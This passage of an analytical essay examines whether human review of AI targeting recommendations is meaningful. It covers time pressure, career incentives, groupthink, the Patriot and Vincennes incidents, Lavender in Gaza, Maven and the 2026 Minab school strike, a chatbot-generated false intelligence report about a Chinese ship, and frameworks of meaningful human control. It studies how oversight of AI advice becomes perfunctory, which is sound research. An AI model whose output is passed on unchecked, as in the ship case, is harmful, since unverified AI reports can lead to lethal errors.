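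A recommendation is effectively binding when the operator is allowed to refuse it but lacks the time or means to judge whether they should. One of those means is training. John Hawley, a U.S. Army psychologist with 35 years of experience with the Patriot missile, wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2017). Operators also need a workable alternative. Devitt (2022), writing on moral responsibility in human-AI teams, points out that experts whose intuition conflicts with a recommendation must either follow it, perhaps without knowing why, or reject it and risk doing something worse. An officer who rejects a list of 50 targets needs another list, and there may be nobody left to draw one up.

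A recommendation is harder to refuse when a person has to explain a refusal but not an agreement. For example, an operator might be able to choose "engage" with one click but have to type a reason for choosing "hold". An operator with three minutes to decide would then lose part of that time to typing if they refused a recommendation to engage.

Personnel who are ordered to follow the software have no formal right to refuse its recommendations. Even when they have that right, a recommendation can be binding in practice if they lack the time or means to refuse it, or if they must explain refusing it but not accepting it.

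None of this is automation bias in itself. Kahn and colleagues argue in their West Point study that if procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is a decision by senior command, not a bias in the operator. In an earlier report, *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use the term more broadly. They treat the organisation as one of three sources of the bias, alongside the user and the technical design, and argue that doctrine, training and procedures can embed it. The narrower use is more helpful because it identifies who has to change something, and teaching operators to be sceptical will achieve little if they have orders to fire.

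Automation bias and a lack of time can be hard to tell apart afterwards. An operator who accepts a system's label after ten seconds may be biased if they had five minutes and a second camera, but not if ten seconds was all they had. An investigator would need to know how long a proper check takes as well as how long the operator spent.

### How volume uses up the time to check

Suppose, for illustration, that ten analysts each spend eight hours a day reviewing recommendations, a total of 4,800 minutes. Each recommendation goes to one analyst, and a thorough check takes 30 minutes.

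| Recommendations per day | Time available for each | Share that could get a thorough check | Analysts needed to check all of them thoroughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 minutes | 100% | 7 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 minutes | 16% | 63 |
| 10,000 | 29 seconds | 1.6% | 625 |

The analysts have the same authority to refuse in every row. At 100 recommendations a day they can look up where a truck came from and watch the earlier footage, but at 10,000 they only have time to read the label and glance at a picture. Requiring two analysts to approve every strike at that volume would leave each of them about 14 seconds per recommendation, so a rule that looks stricter could make each check shallower.

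An opinion article in War on the Rocks makes a similar calculation for the American war with Iran in 2026. A thousand strikes in 24 hours, the pace widely cited for that war, leaves about 86 seconds per decision if the decisions are made one after another. In practice, several headquarters can decide at once, and planners may have prepared some targets long before the first day, so the figure describes the pace of the whole force, not the time any one officer had.

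According to the article, questioning a program's reasoning can also take up the time the program saves. In the example above, a commander who buys software to process 1,000 recommendations a day with ten analysts would need 53 more analysts to check them all thoroughly.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known figures on how far software can shrink a targeting staff come from the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The corps developed its version of the Maven Smart System, which helps soldiers find and choose targets and passes strike requests up the chain of command, in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco (2024), who interviewed people involved and visited one exercise, reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the corps used a cell of about 20 people to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The Iraq cell,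 widely seen as the most efficient in American military history, had the benefit of more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets.

This comparison measures efficiency, not how many wrong targets either cell would have approved. The exercises progress from simulations to live fire against practice targets, so they are a weak test of whether 20 people would notice a family in a truck. If those 20 had to make all 1,000 decisions in an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, while a staff of 2,000 could spend two person-hours on each one.

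The hundredfold cut in staff overstates how much checking has been lost, however, because much of a large staff's work is not checking. In CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalls that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If this was true of the Iraq cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 people would have done full time. Twenty people using software that did all the gathering would do a third as much. This comparison rests on a rough estimate from someone who championed the software.

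Gathering data may also have worked as a check. An analyst who phones another unit for a radar track might learn that the radar was faulty that morning, which they would not learn from a screen that merges the track automatically. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. An exercise with developers close by is a good place to notice such a problem, but twenty people in the middle of a war may be too busy to notice it.

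Organisations can also remove a check because the system has improved. Devitt describes how Uber cut the crew of its self-driving test cars from two people to one in 2017. The second person had watched for hazards, discussed them with the driver and written up problems for the company. By then the cars made mistakes much less often, which also made a lone operator more tempted to look at a phone. The following year one of the cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while its operator was on her phone. According to Devitt, the operator alone bore the legal liability.

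A second person might not have prevented the Uber crash. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, crews of two missed as many automation failures as people working alone. But Uber's second person had a separate task, which is probably a better check than having two people watch the same screen.

A cut from 2,000 people to 20 would also be hard to reverse. If the software fails or the commander stops trusting it, the army cannot quickly reassemble the old staff, and the remaining staff may have lost the skill to find targets without the software. Refusing the recommended targets may then mean striking nothing, which few commanders could keep up for long.

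### What refusing costs the officer

An officer who receives a recommendation to strike a truck can expect to be treated differently depending on whether they strike it and who turns out to be inside.

| | The recommendation was right | The recommendation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The officer follows it | The strike stops an attack, and nobody asks the officer for an explanation | A farmer dies, and the officer can point to the label |
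| The officer refuses it | Attackers reach the gate, and the officer must explain why they ignored a correct warning | A farmer drives on, and probably nobody learns that the officer was right |

The lower right cell matters most for the officer's incentives. A human reviewer is there to refuse wrong recommendations, but doing so rarely earns credit, because a truck that drives away leaves no proof that it was harmless.

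Let q be the probability that the recommendation is right, L_w the officer's expected personal loss from following a wrong one, and L_r their expected personal loss from refusing a right one. If correct decisions cost the officer nothing, refusing is the safer career choice when

q < L_w / (L_w + L_r)

This has the same form as the threshold for engaging, but uses the officer's own losses instead of the harm to other people. Suppose that either mistake would bring the same punishment, and that everyone notices an attack on the gate but investigators discover only one in ten strikes on the wrong vehicle. L_r is then ten times L_w, and refusing is safer for the officer only if the recommendation has less than about a 9 per cent chance of being right. But if killing a civilian is nine times as bad as missing an attacker, the officer should strike only when that chance is above 90 per cent. Between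 9 and 90 per cent, the officer protects their career by ordering a strike they ought to refuse.

Other situations reverse the incentive. If the target is a suspected commander in a block of flats, a strike on the wrong flat may be on the news that evening, while nobody outside the headquarters will hear about a missed opportunity. The article in War on the Rocks argues that commanders have every incentive to want safeguards because a mistaken strike puts their careers, and potentially their liberty, at risk. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were most averse to the software's advice when a strike risked high collateral damage, which could equally reflect fear of blame or concern for civilians.

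Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research which found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are equally bad. This favours refusal when the system waits for approval, because an officer who refuses just doesn't fire. If the system launches unless someone vetoes it, the same tendency favours letting the launch go ahead, because an officer who doesn't veto a wrong launch has only failed to intervene.

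Refusing is therefore likely to be riskier for an officer's career than approving when the threat is to the officer's own side, when the organisation records refusals but not approvals, and when nobody investigates who died in a strike. How often officers suffer for refusing is an open question, because none of the experiments described so far put a career at stake. The nearest evidence comes from the study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, in which making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors.

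In one civilian case, an institution placed a heavy burden of proof on people who contradicted a computer. The UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, because of a faulty accounting system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that people accepted the system's output despite substantial evidence that it was wrong, and preferred the unlikely explanation that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves. The Post Office treated anyone whose till did not match the system's figure as a suspect, even though the system was not AI and made no recommendations.

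### Pressure from the group and from above

Armed forces rarely leave a strike to one person, so a wrong recommendation usually has to get past several people. The protection this gives depends on whether they judge independently. Suppose three officers must all approve a strike, and each of them alone would approve a wrong one 20 per cent of the time. If their judgements are independent, all three will approve it 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the other two go along with whoever speaks first, the figure is 20 per cent, though the strike still has three approvals on paper.

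Groupthink is the tendency of a close-knit group to suppress doubts for the sake of agreement. A recommendation on a shared screen could make it worse by giving the group a position to agree on before anyone has spoken. There is little direct evidence that this happens in targeting. The crew experiment does not show whether the two people deferred to each other or made the same mistake separately, or whether a lieutenant would contradict a colonel. Kahn and colleagues suggest that team experiments could test the effect of procedures that require too much trust in a system.

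Giving people different questions to answer may make a recommendation easier to refuse. According to War on the Rocks, in British targeting doctrine a legal adviser considers whether a strike would comply with international law, while a policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead. A lawful strike could still wreck secret ceasefire talks, for example. If a truck is mislabelled, the label could mislead both advisers, but even a correct label would not settle whether the strike should go ahead.

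There is better evidence that an institution's assurances affect people. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told the adviser was still in training. These descriptions were unrelated to whether the advice was right. The result therefore suggests that an armed force could lead its staff to accept more wrong advice just by overstating how well it had tested the software.

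Commanders can also apply pressure through what they measure. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that when an armed force associates success with the speed and scale of targeting, there is less opportunity to deliberate and judgement risks becoming procedural. In Probasco's account of Maven, General Michael Kurilla, who then led the 18th Airborne Corps, judged the programme's leaders by the efficiency of targeting instead of by software milestones. This made sense for managing developers because it left them free to change their plans. But if a commander judged a targeting staff the same way, every refusal would count against them because it would take time and produce no strike. This is so far only an argument, and testing it would require records of how often the same staff rejected recommendations at different tempos.

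### When speed leaves more time for judgement

Faster software can also give people more time to think. By Cukor's estimate, ten analysts working eight hours a day would once have spent a combined 144 minutes a day on analysis, or about a minute and a half per target at 100 targets a day. If software did all the gathering, they would have 48 minutes per target. The time per target would fall back to its old level at about 3,300 targets a day. At 1,000 a day, they would have more than three times as long for each target as before, and at 10,000, about a third as long.

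Whether speed leads to more careful decisions therefore depends on how much of the saved time goes into additional targets. CSIS reports that the United States, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before. It maintains that the system can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour. A tenfold increase is within the margin that Cukor's estimate implies if the number of analysts stays the same. The 18th Airborne Corps' exercises show that an army may prefer to use the savings to cut staff.

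Reviewers could also give every recommendation a ten-second look and check only the hard ones thoroughly. At 1,000 recommendations a day, the quick looks would take the ten analysts just under 3 hours in total and leave time for 154 thorough checks. If 5 per cent of cases are hard, that is enough for all 50. At 10,000 a day, the quick looks would take 28 hours and leave time for 104 thorough checks, so about 400 of the 500 hard cases would get only a quick look.

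The plan also requires someone to recognise which cases are hard. If the staff rely on the software's confidence score, they will miss the cases in which the score is high but the recommendation is wrong.

Commanders can choose a slower pace. The ten analysts could thoroughly check 160 recommendations a day, and their commander could set that as the limit. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that an armed force which deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for failing to take the precautions the law requires. This argument is persuasive for a depot, which will still be there tomorrow. But a slower pace also carries risks, because rocket launchers that the staff had no time to consider may fire that night. War on the Rocks accepts that the case for matching an enemy's speed is not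 necessarily wrong, and proposes using AI to challenge recommendations as fast as other software produces them. Reviewers would then also have to decide how far to rely on the AI's challenges.

In the case of the truck at the gate, the driver determines how quickly the operator must decide, and the commander cannot extend three minutes to thirty. But the army chose where to put the camera. If the truck is travelling at 60 km/h, detecting it two kilometres further out would give the operator two more minutes.

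## What is known from wars: Patriot, Vincennes, Gaza and Iran

On 23 March 2003, the crew of an American Patriot battery in Kuwait had about a minute to judge an object that their air defence system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Their screen showed it heading straight for them. They sent it an electronic challenge, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically, and got no answer, so they fired. The object was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, and both men on board died.

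The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the crew had followed their rules for self-defence. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile from the way it was flying, using criteria broad enough to cover such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery also lacked much of its communications equipment, so the crew could not easily check with others. According to the board, the U.S. Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had not trained this crew to recognise false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

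Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. This time the system had mistaken a jet for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that a headquarters ordered the battery to make its launchers ready, and that the system, which was in automatic mode, then launched by itself. If so, the soldiers took a step they saw as preparation, and the system fired without anyone accepting a recommendation to do so.

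The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in the war and published a summary in 2005. It found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not this war, in which Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine correct ones, so nearly a third of its missile alerts would be wrong. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

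Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use Patriot as their example of over-reliance that comes from the organisation. The British findings support this view, since the crew in Kuwait acted as the Army had trained them.

### The Vincennes and the data nobody used

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, had tracked the airliner correctly from soon after take-off. Writers on automation often cite this as a case of people overriding a machine that was right.

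The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's recorded data with what the crew remembered. In the recordings, the aircraft climbed steadily and transmitted a civilian identification code. Crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards the ship and had transmitted a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

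But in the investigation's account, Rogers acted on what his crew told him rather than rejecting correct information he had seen on a screen. The large displays in front of him did not show altitude, and operators had to compare successive numbers on a small readout to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The military code may have come from a different aircraft. Fogarty's team thought an operator had probably left the equipment that reads such codes pointed at the airport, which military aircraft also used. The team attributed much of the rest to stress and to an unconscious tendency to fit new data to the attack the crew expected.

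The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, followed the same aircraft and decided that it was not a threat. Such cases rarely offer a second judgment for comparison. Unlike Rogers, he was not fighting gunboats, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the available information did not make Rogers's conclusion unavoidable.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita contrast the Navy's approach to Aegis, which favoured human judgement, with the Army's approach to Patriot, but neither approach prevented a disaster. Telling operators to trust the software less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped Flight 655, whose passengers would have been safer if the Vincennes crew had trusted the software more.

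### Lists of people and buildings in Gaza

Patriot and Aegis crews judged one object at a time. In Gaza, according to Israeli intelligence officers, the army used software to produce long lists of targets. The journalist Yuval Abraham described two such systems in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call*: the Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which proposes people. Six unnamed officers told Abraham in 2024 that Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

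At one stage Lavender had marked 37,000 people. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes one of the officers involved, who said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and felt he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

Abraham's sources also said that staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time, after which the army authorised them to use its lists widely. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 of the people listed had no real link to the armed groups. The sources said that reviewers mostly used their 20 seconds to confirm that the target was a man. That check can catch women listed by mistake but not men, such as a teacher who shares a name with a fighter.

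Checking each of 37,000 people for twenty seconds would take one officer about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour working days. At ten minutes each, ten officers would have needed 77 working days. An army that wanted better checks could have done them, though not in the first weeks of the war.

The Israeli military denied the reporting's central claim, saying it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides could be describing the same software, because an officer with 20 seconds per name can use a database that combines sources and attaches a score as a list of suspects. The two sides disagree about whether analysts examined targets independently. The military cites its rules, while the officers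 describe their practice, and outsiders have no review records to check whether the practice followed the rules.

According to Abraham's sources, the figure of 37,000 also depended on where the army set the threshold for counting someone as an operative. They said a lower threshold brought in police officers and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of fighters. Whoever set the threshold decided how much confidence was enough to put a person on the list. The same kind of threshold separates "hostile" from "civilian" on the screen at the base.

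Later reporting focused more on such choices by commanders. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued at the start of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike, and that officers often estimated the civilian risk with a crude statistical model. Such an order would have led to more civilian deaths even if every name on the list had been correct.

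If the officers' account is accurate, most of what happened resulted from commanders' decisions rather than automation bias in individual reviewers. Commanders knew the error rate from the sample, accepted it, and set a procedure that gave nobody time to find the mistakes. This may also explain why the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were wary of software recommendations while these officers approved them by the dozen. Participants in the experiment could decide how far to trust the system, but the officers in Abraham's account had to follow a decision their organisation had already made.

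### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States has used AI more in the Iran war of 2026 than in any earlier conflict, according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026). The main tool is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which let a small Army cell match the output of a staff of thousands in exercises. It merges more than 150 kinds of data, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. In March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated how a user can find a possible target and move it into a workflow for commanders. Before Maven, he said, people had moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

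Maven also contains a language model, Anthropic's Claude. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. If so, a lawyer who starts from that draft sees the system's conclusion before forming their own, much like an operator who sees the system's label for a truck before looking at the truck itself.

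Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring that "AI is not making lethal decisions". This is probably true in the sense that humans formally approve strikes.

Maven's computer vision, which recognises objects in images, is roughly 60 per cent accurate according to Military Times, and Airwars reports that its accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in desert terrain. These figures are worrying for moving targets such as trucks, but they have little bearing on the war's best-known error, which involved a building whose position was already known.

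### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch, play markings and brightly painted walls at the school. The school also had its own website.

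Within two weeks, Pentagon investigators preliminarily concluded that American forces were responsible for the strike. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) cites a New York Times report that it was a targeting mistake made during attacks on the neighbouring base. Sources told CNN that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had set the coordinates using outdated material supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

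At that stage nobody had established what part Maven played. In the Bloomberg investigation published in September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said staff had entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets. They said it was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility and emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. So Maven did not discover the site, but it is less clear whether the software itself moved the school onto the first day's list or planners did so while working in Maven.

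An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database. The old classification therefore stayed in place for almost seven years and passed into Maven with the rest of the data.

The officials believed that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven. Staff had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but the investigators could not explain why they expected this. This is close to an omission error, because staff who believe that a program checks the age of its data will take the absence of a warning as a sign that the data are current. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in them, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If this means that Maven could not flag such deficiencies in February, staff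 were relying on a safeguard that did not exist.

After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies.

Other checks had also weakened. The White House's demand for an overwhelming first blow left less time to finalise the targets. Preparing target lists had taken staff hours in earlier wars, but Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, leaving one of ten team members at Central Command. Nobody from those teams reviewed the school, and the officials were unsure whether a review would have raised doubts.

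Staff can also carry out target vetting, an optional step in which they check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it remains unclear whether anyone started this step for the site in Minab. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

#### Whether people or software were to blame

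Former military officials gave a different account in March, reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They blamed the people who build target lists over many years from intelligence and satellite pictures. They said these people had missed the new walls and the public information about the school, or had failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since software could have compared old and new images or found the school through an internet search.

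The two accounts are largely compatible. People made the original mistake, and staff using Maven then failed to catch it. Bloomberg's sources had direct knowledge of the inquiry, so their account deserves more weight on what happened inside Central Command. But they were unnamed, and some may have had reasons to blame software or budget cuts instead of colleagues.

How much Maven mattered depends on what the staff would have done without it. With the same database and several more hours, they might still have approved the school as a target, because its entry described a military facility. To catch the error, they would have had to look at a recent image or search for the site's name. The analyst who looked in 2019 saw the change, but there is no way to know whether a staff with more time would have checked.

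#### Official findings so far

A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the report is not binding.

The Pentagon has not published its own findings. Officials described the investigation as nearly complete for several months, but advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. The Pentagon had still not given the causes of the strike by 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в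 Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian report that draws on The Atlantic.

In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final decision in the strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Even if he is right, it matters more what information that person had, because an officer who approves a site labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility has not decided to strike a school.

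#### Why the death tolls differ

Reported death tolls vary by more than 20. In June, ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) gave a figure between the highest and lowest.

| Report | Month in 2026 | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| Common Dreams | March | At least 175, mostly children |
| Military Times, from UN and Iranian officials | March | At least 168, more than 100 of them under 12 |
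| Lyngaas, from Iranian state media | May | At least 168 children |
| ABC News | June | More than 165 |
| Los Angeles Times | September | More than 150, including at least 123 children |
| EconoTimes, from the UN mission | October | 157 |
| 72news.ru | November | More than 170 |

Some of the difference comes from the wording. "More than 150" is consistent with every other total in the table. The figure 168 appears once for everyone killed and once for children alone. The second is probably the total misreported as the number of children, because 168 children killed would imply a total well above most of the others.

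That still leaves a gap between the UN mission's count of 157 dead and the early count of at least 175, though the mistake was exceptionally deadly by either count. First counts after a bombing are often unreliable, since rescuers may record the same person twice or count someone as dead who is in hospital. The mission had months to investigate, so its figure is probably the best available. At least 123 of the dead were children.

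### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, the American military prepared to stop a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

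The error began with an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which summarises CNN's findings, the analyst used a chatbot to examine information about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military.

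The second step may have done as much damage as the first. A chatbot's answer on an analyst's screen looks like something to check, but once it has the headings and phrasing of an intelligence report, readers will assume that a trained person has already checked it. The officials who received this report treated it as ordinary intelligence. If they did not know that a chatbot had been involved, they could hardly have adjusted their trust to account for it.

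Military officials, whom CNN's sources did not name, caught the error shortly before the operation. They looked more closely at the report and found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had wrongly identified the cargo. By then, two of the sources said, armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air. One source claimed that the report "almost started a war", but this is a judgement about how China would have reacted, which no one can verify.

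People did stop this recommendation, which is evidence that human review can work. But the review came very late. The officials also had more time than a Patriot crew, and the target was unusual. A step like boarding a Chinese ship makes senior people ask how good the evidence is. If a report of the same quality had been about a warehouse, one of a thousand targets that day, they might not have read it twice.

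CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government one. Officials familiar with the various systems told CNN that the government had no single standard for checking the output.

### Tracing a strike back to the advice

Investigators could reconstruct the Patriot and Vincennes incidents because they had access to the crews and, for the Vincennes, to recordings of what the system had displayed. With newer software, an armed force may not know whether a system played any part in what happened.

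American aircraft hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria on the night of 2 February 2024. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that machine learning from Project Maven had helped identify the targets. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres from a parked car. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

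Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the mistake. A Central Command spokesperson replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", but then added that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. If nobody keeps records of which strikes involved AI, the lack of any indication is weak evidence that AI was not used.

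Airwars has read hundreds of the American military's assessments of civilian harm, which cover whether civilians died but not what technology was used to choose the target. The agency that runs Project Maven uses AI so routinely that it has created a standard notice for intelligence products made with AI. It should therefore be possible to note in a strike's file that such a product contributed. The note would show that a commander received AI advice, but not how much it affected the decision.

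An older case is better documented but raises the same difficulty. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle carrying a farm worker and two friends. A ground commander called in an attack, in which the two friends died and the worker lost his right arm. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, which summarises reporting by The Intercept and Airwars, notes that the military rejected the worker's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's detection came before the attack, but it is unclear whether it led the commander to order it. During a raid on one of the most wanted men in the world, a commander might have attacked an approaching vehicle regardless of who or what had spotted it.

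In a war there is no unaided group to compare such a commander with, and the commander's own memory may be no more reliable than that of the pilots who remembered evidence that was never there. The captain of the Sides is about the closest comparison in the wartime record, but he had a different crew and was in a calmer position.

Counting many strikes might avoid the problem, but only if little else changed when the software was introduced. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. In Somalia, American strikes and civilian deaths both rose after Maven's introduction, but policy changes contributed to the rise. The figures therefore do not establish that the software made strikes more dangerous, though they do weaken any claim that its benefits for civilians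 are proven.

The publicly known cases are also a biased sample, because reporters and inquiries look into strikes that killed the wrong people. If an officer in February had noticed a playground in a satellite picture and removed another school from the list, or if Maven had flagged one, there would have been no strike to investigate. By the Pentagon's count, American forces hit about 13,000 targets in the first weeks of the war. Nobody can calculate from the Minab strike how often people followed the system's advice when they should not have. That would require knowing how many recommendations reviewers rejected and how many of those were wrong.

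## What meaningful human control requires when a system recommends

Meaningful human control requires people to have enough knowledge, time and power over a use of force for it to be their decision. Campaigners and researchers first demanded it for autonomous weapons. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 3,000 AI experts signed a letter in 2015 calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

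Adding a human approver to a weapon that fires by itself would go some way towards meeting the demand for meaningful human control, but it does nothing for decision support, where somebody already approves every strike. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 distinguished meaningful control from perfunctory control. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that this distinction applies fully to software that only advises. Witnesses told the U.S. Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

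### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the people and machines together respond to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and use the system, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Tracing means that an outcome leads back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for its effects.

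One way to test for tracking is to change a single fact. Suppose there are children in the back of the truck. If the strike goes ahead unchanged, the arrangement has failed to respond to a reason that should have stopped it. The person in the isolated room who presses a button whenever a light comes on fails this test, even though they approve every shot.

Tracking depends heavily on which reasons count as relevant. If a commander wants only to carry out as many strikes as possible, software may serve that aim very well. International humanitarian law sets a minimum by requiring attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, whatever the commander wants.

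Van Diggelen and colleagues take the stricter view that people must make all moral decisions. A machine may carry out a decision that a person has already made, as a guided torpedo does when it hits the ship a crew has chosen. But they rule out any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Taken literally, this would forbid every useful recommendation, because a recommendation is useful only if it can change the outcome.

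Their distinction between prior and real-time control offers a more workable standard. People exercise prior control before a moral problem arises, when they have time to think but know less about the circumstances. They exercise real-time control once it arises, with better information but perhaps too little time. At the base, a commander who decides how heavily the software weighs killing a farmer against missing an attacker exercises prior control over its advice. The operator who sees the children exercises real-time control, and needs it because no commander can foresee every situation.

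### Two ways to run out of time

Amoroso and colleagues call their standard "extended" meaningful human control because it covers decision support as well as weapons. They adapt a 2021 requirement for autonomous weapons from the International Committee of the Red Cross. Under their standard, decision-makers must be able to judge whether the system's picture of the situation is correct, form a well-informed view of its recommendation, estimate the effects of acting on it, and filter its advice. The human can then act as a fail-safe, catching the system's mistakes. Amoroso and colleagues also want a human in the process so that someone can answer for the result and a moral agent makes the decision.

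Amoroso and colleagues illustrate the problem with two scenarios. In the first, AI helps detect nuclear missile launches. Missiles typically arrive in less than 30 minutes, and supporters hope that faster processing will leave leaders more of that time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues reply that good test results do not rule out a rare false alarm. AI can also make mistakes that a human observer would easily avoid, and its reasoning may be hard to examine. Somebody must therefore verify the alarm, and this could take more time than the software saved.

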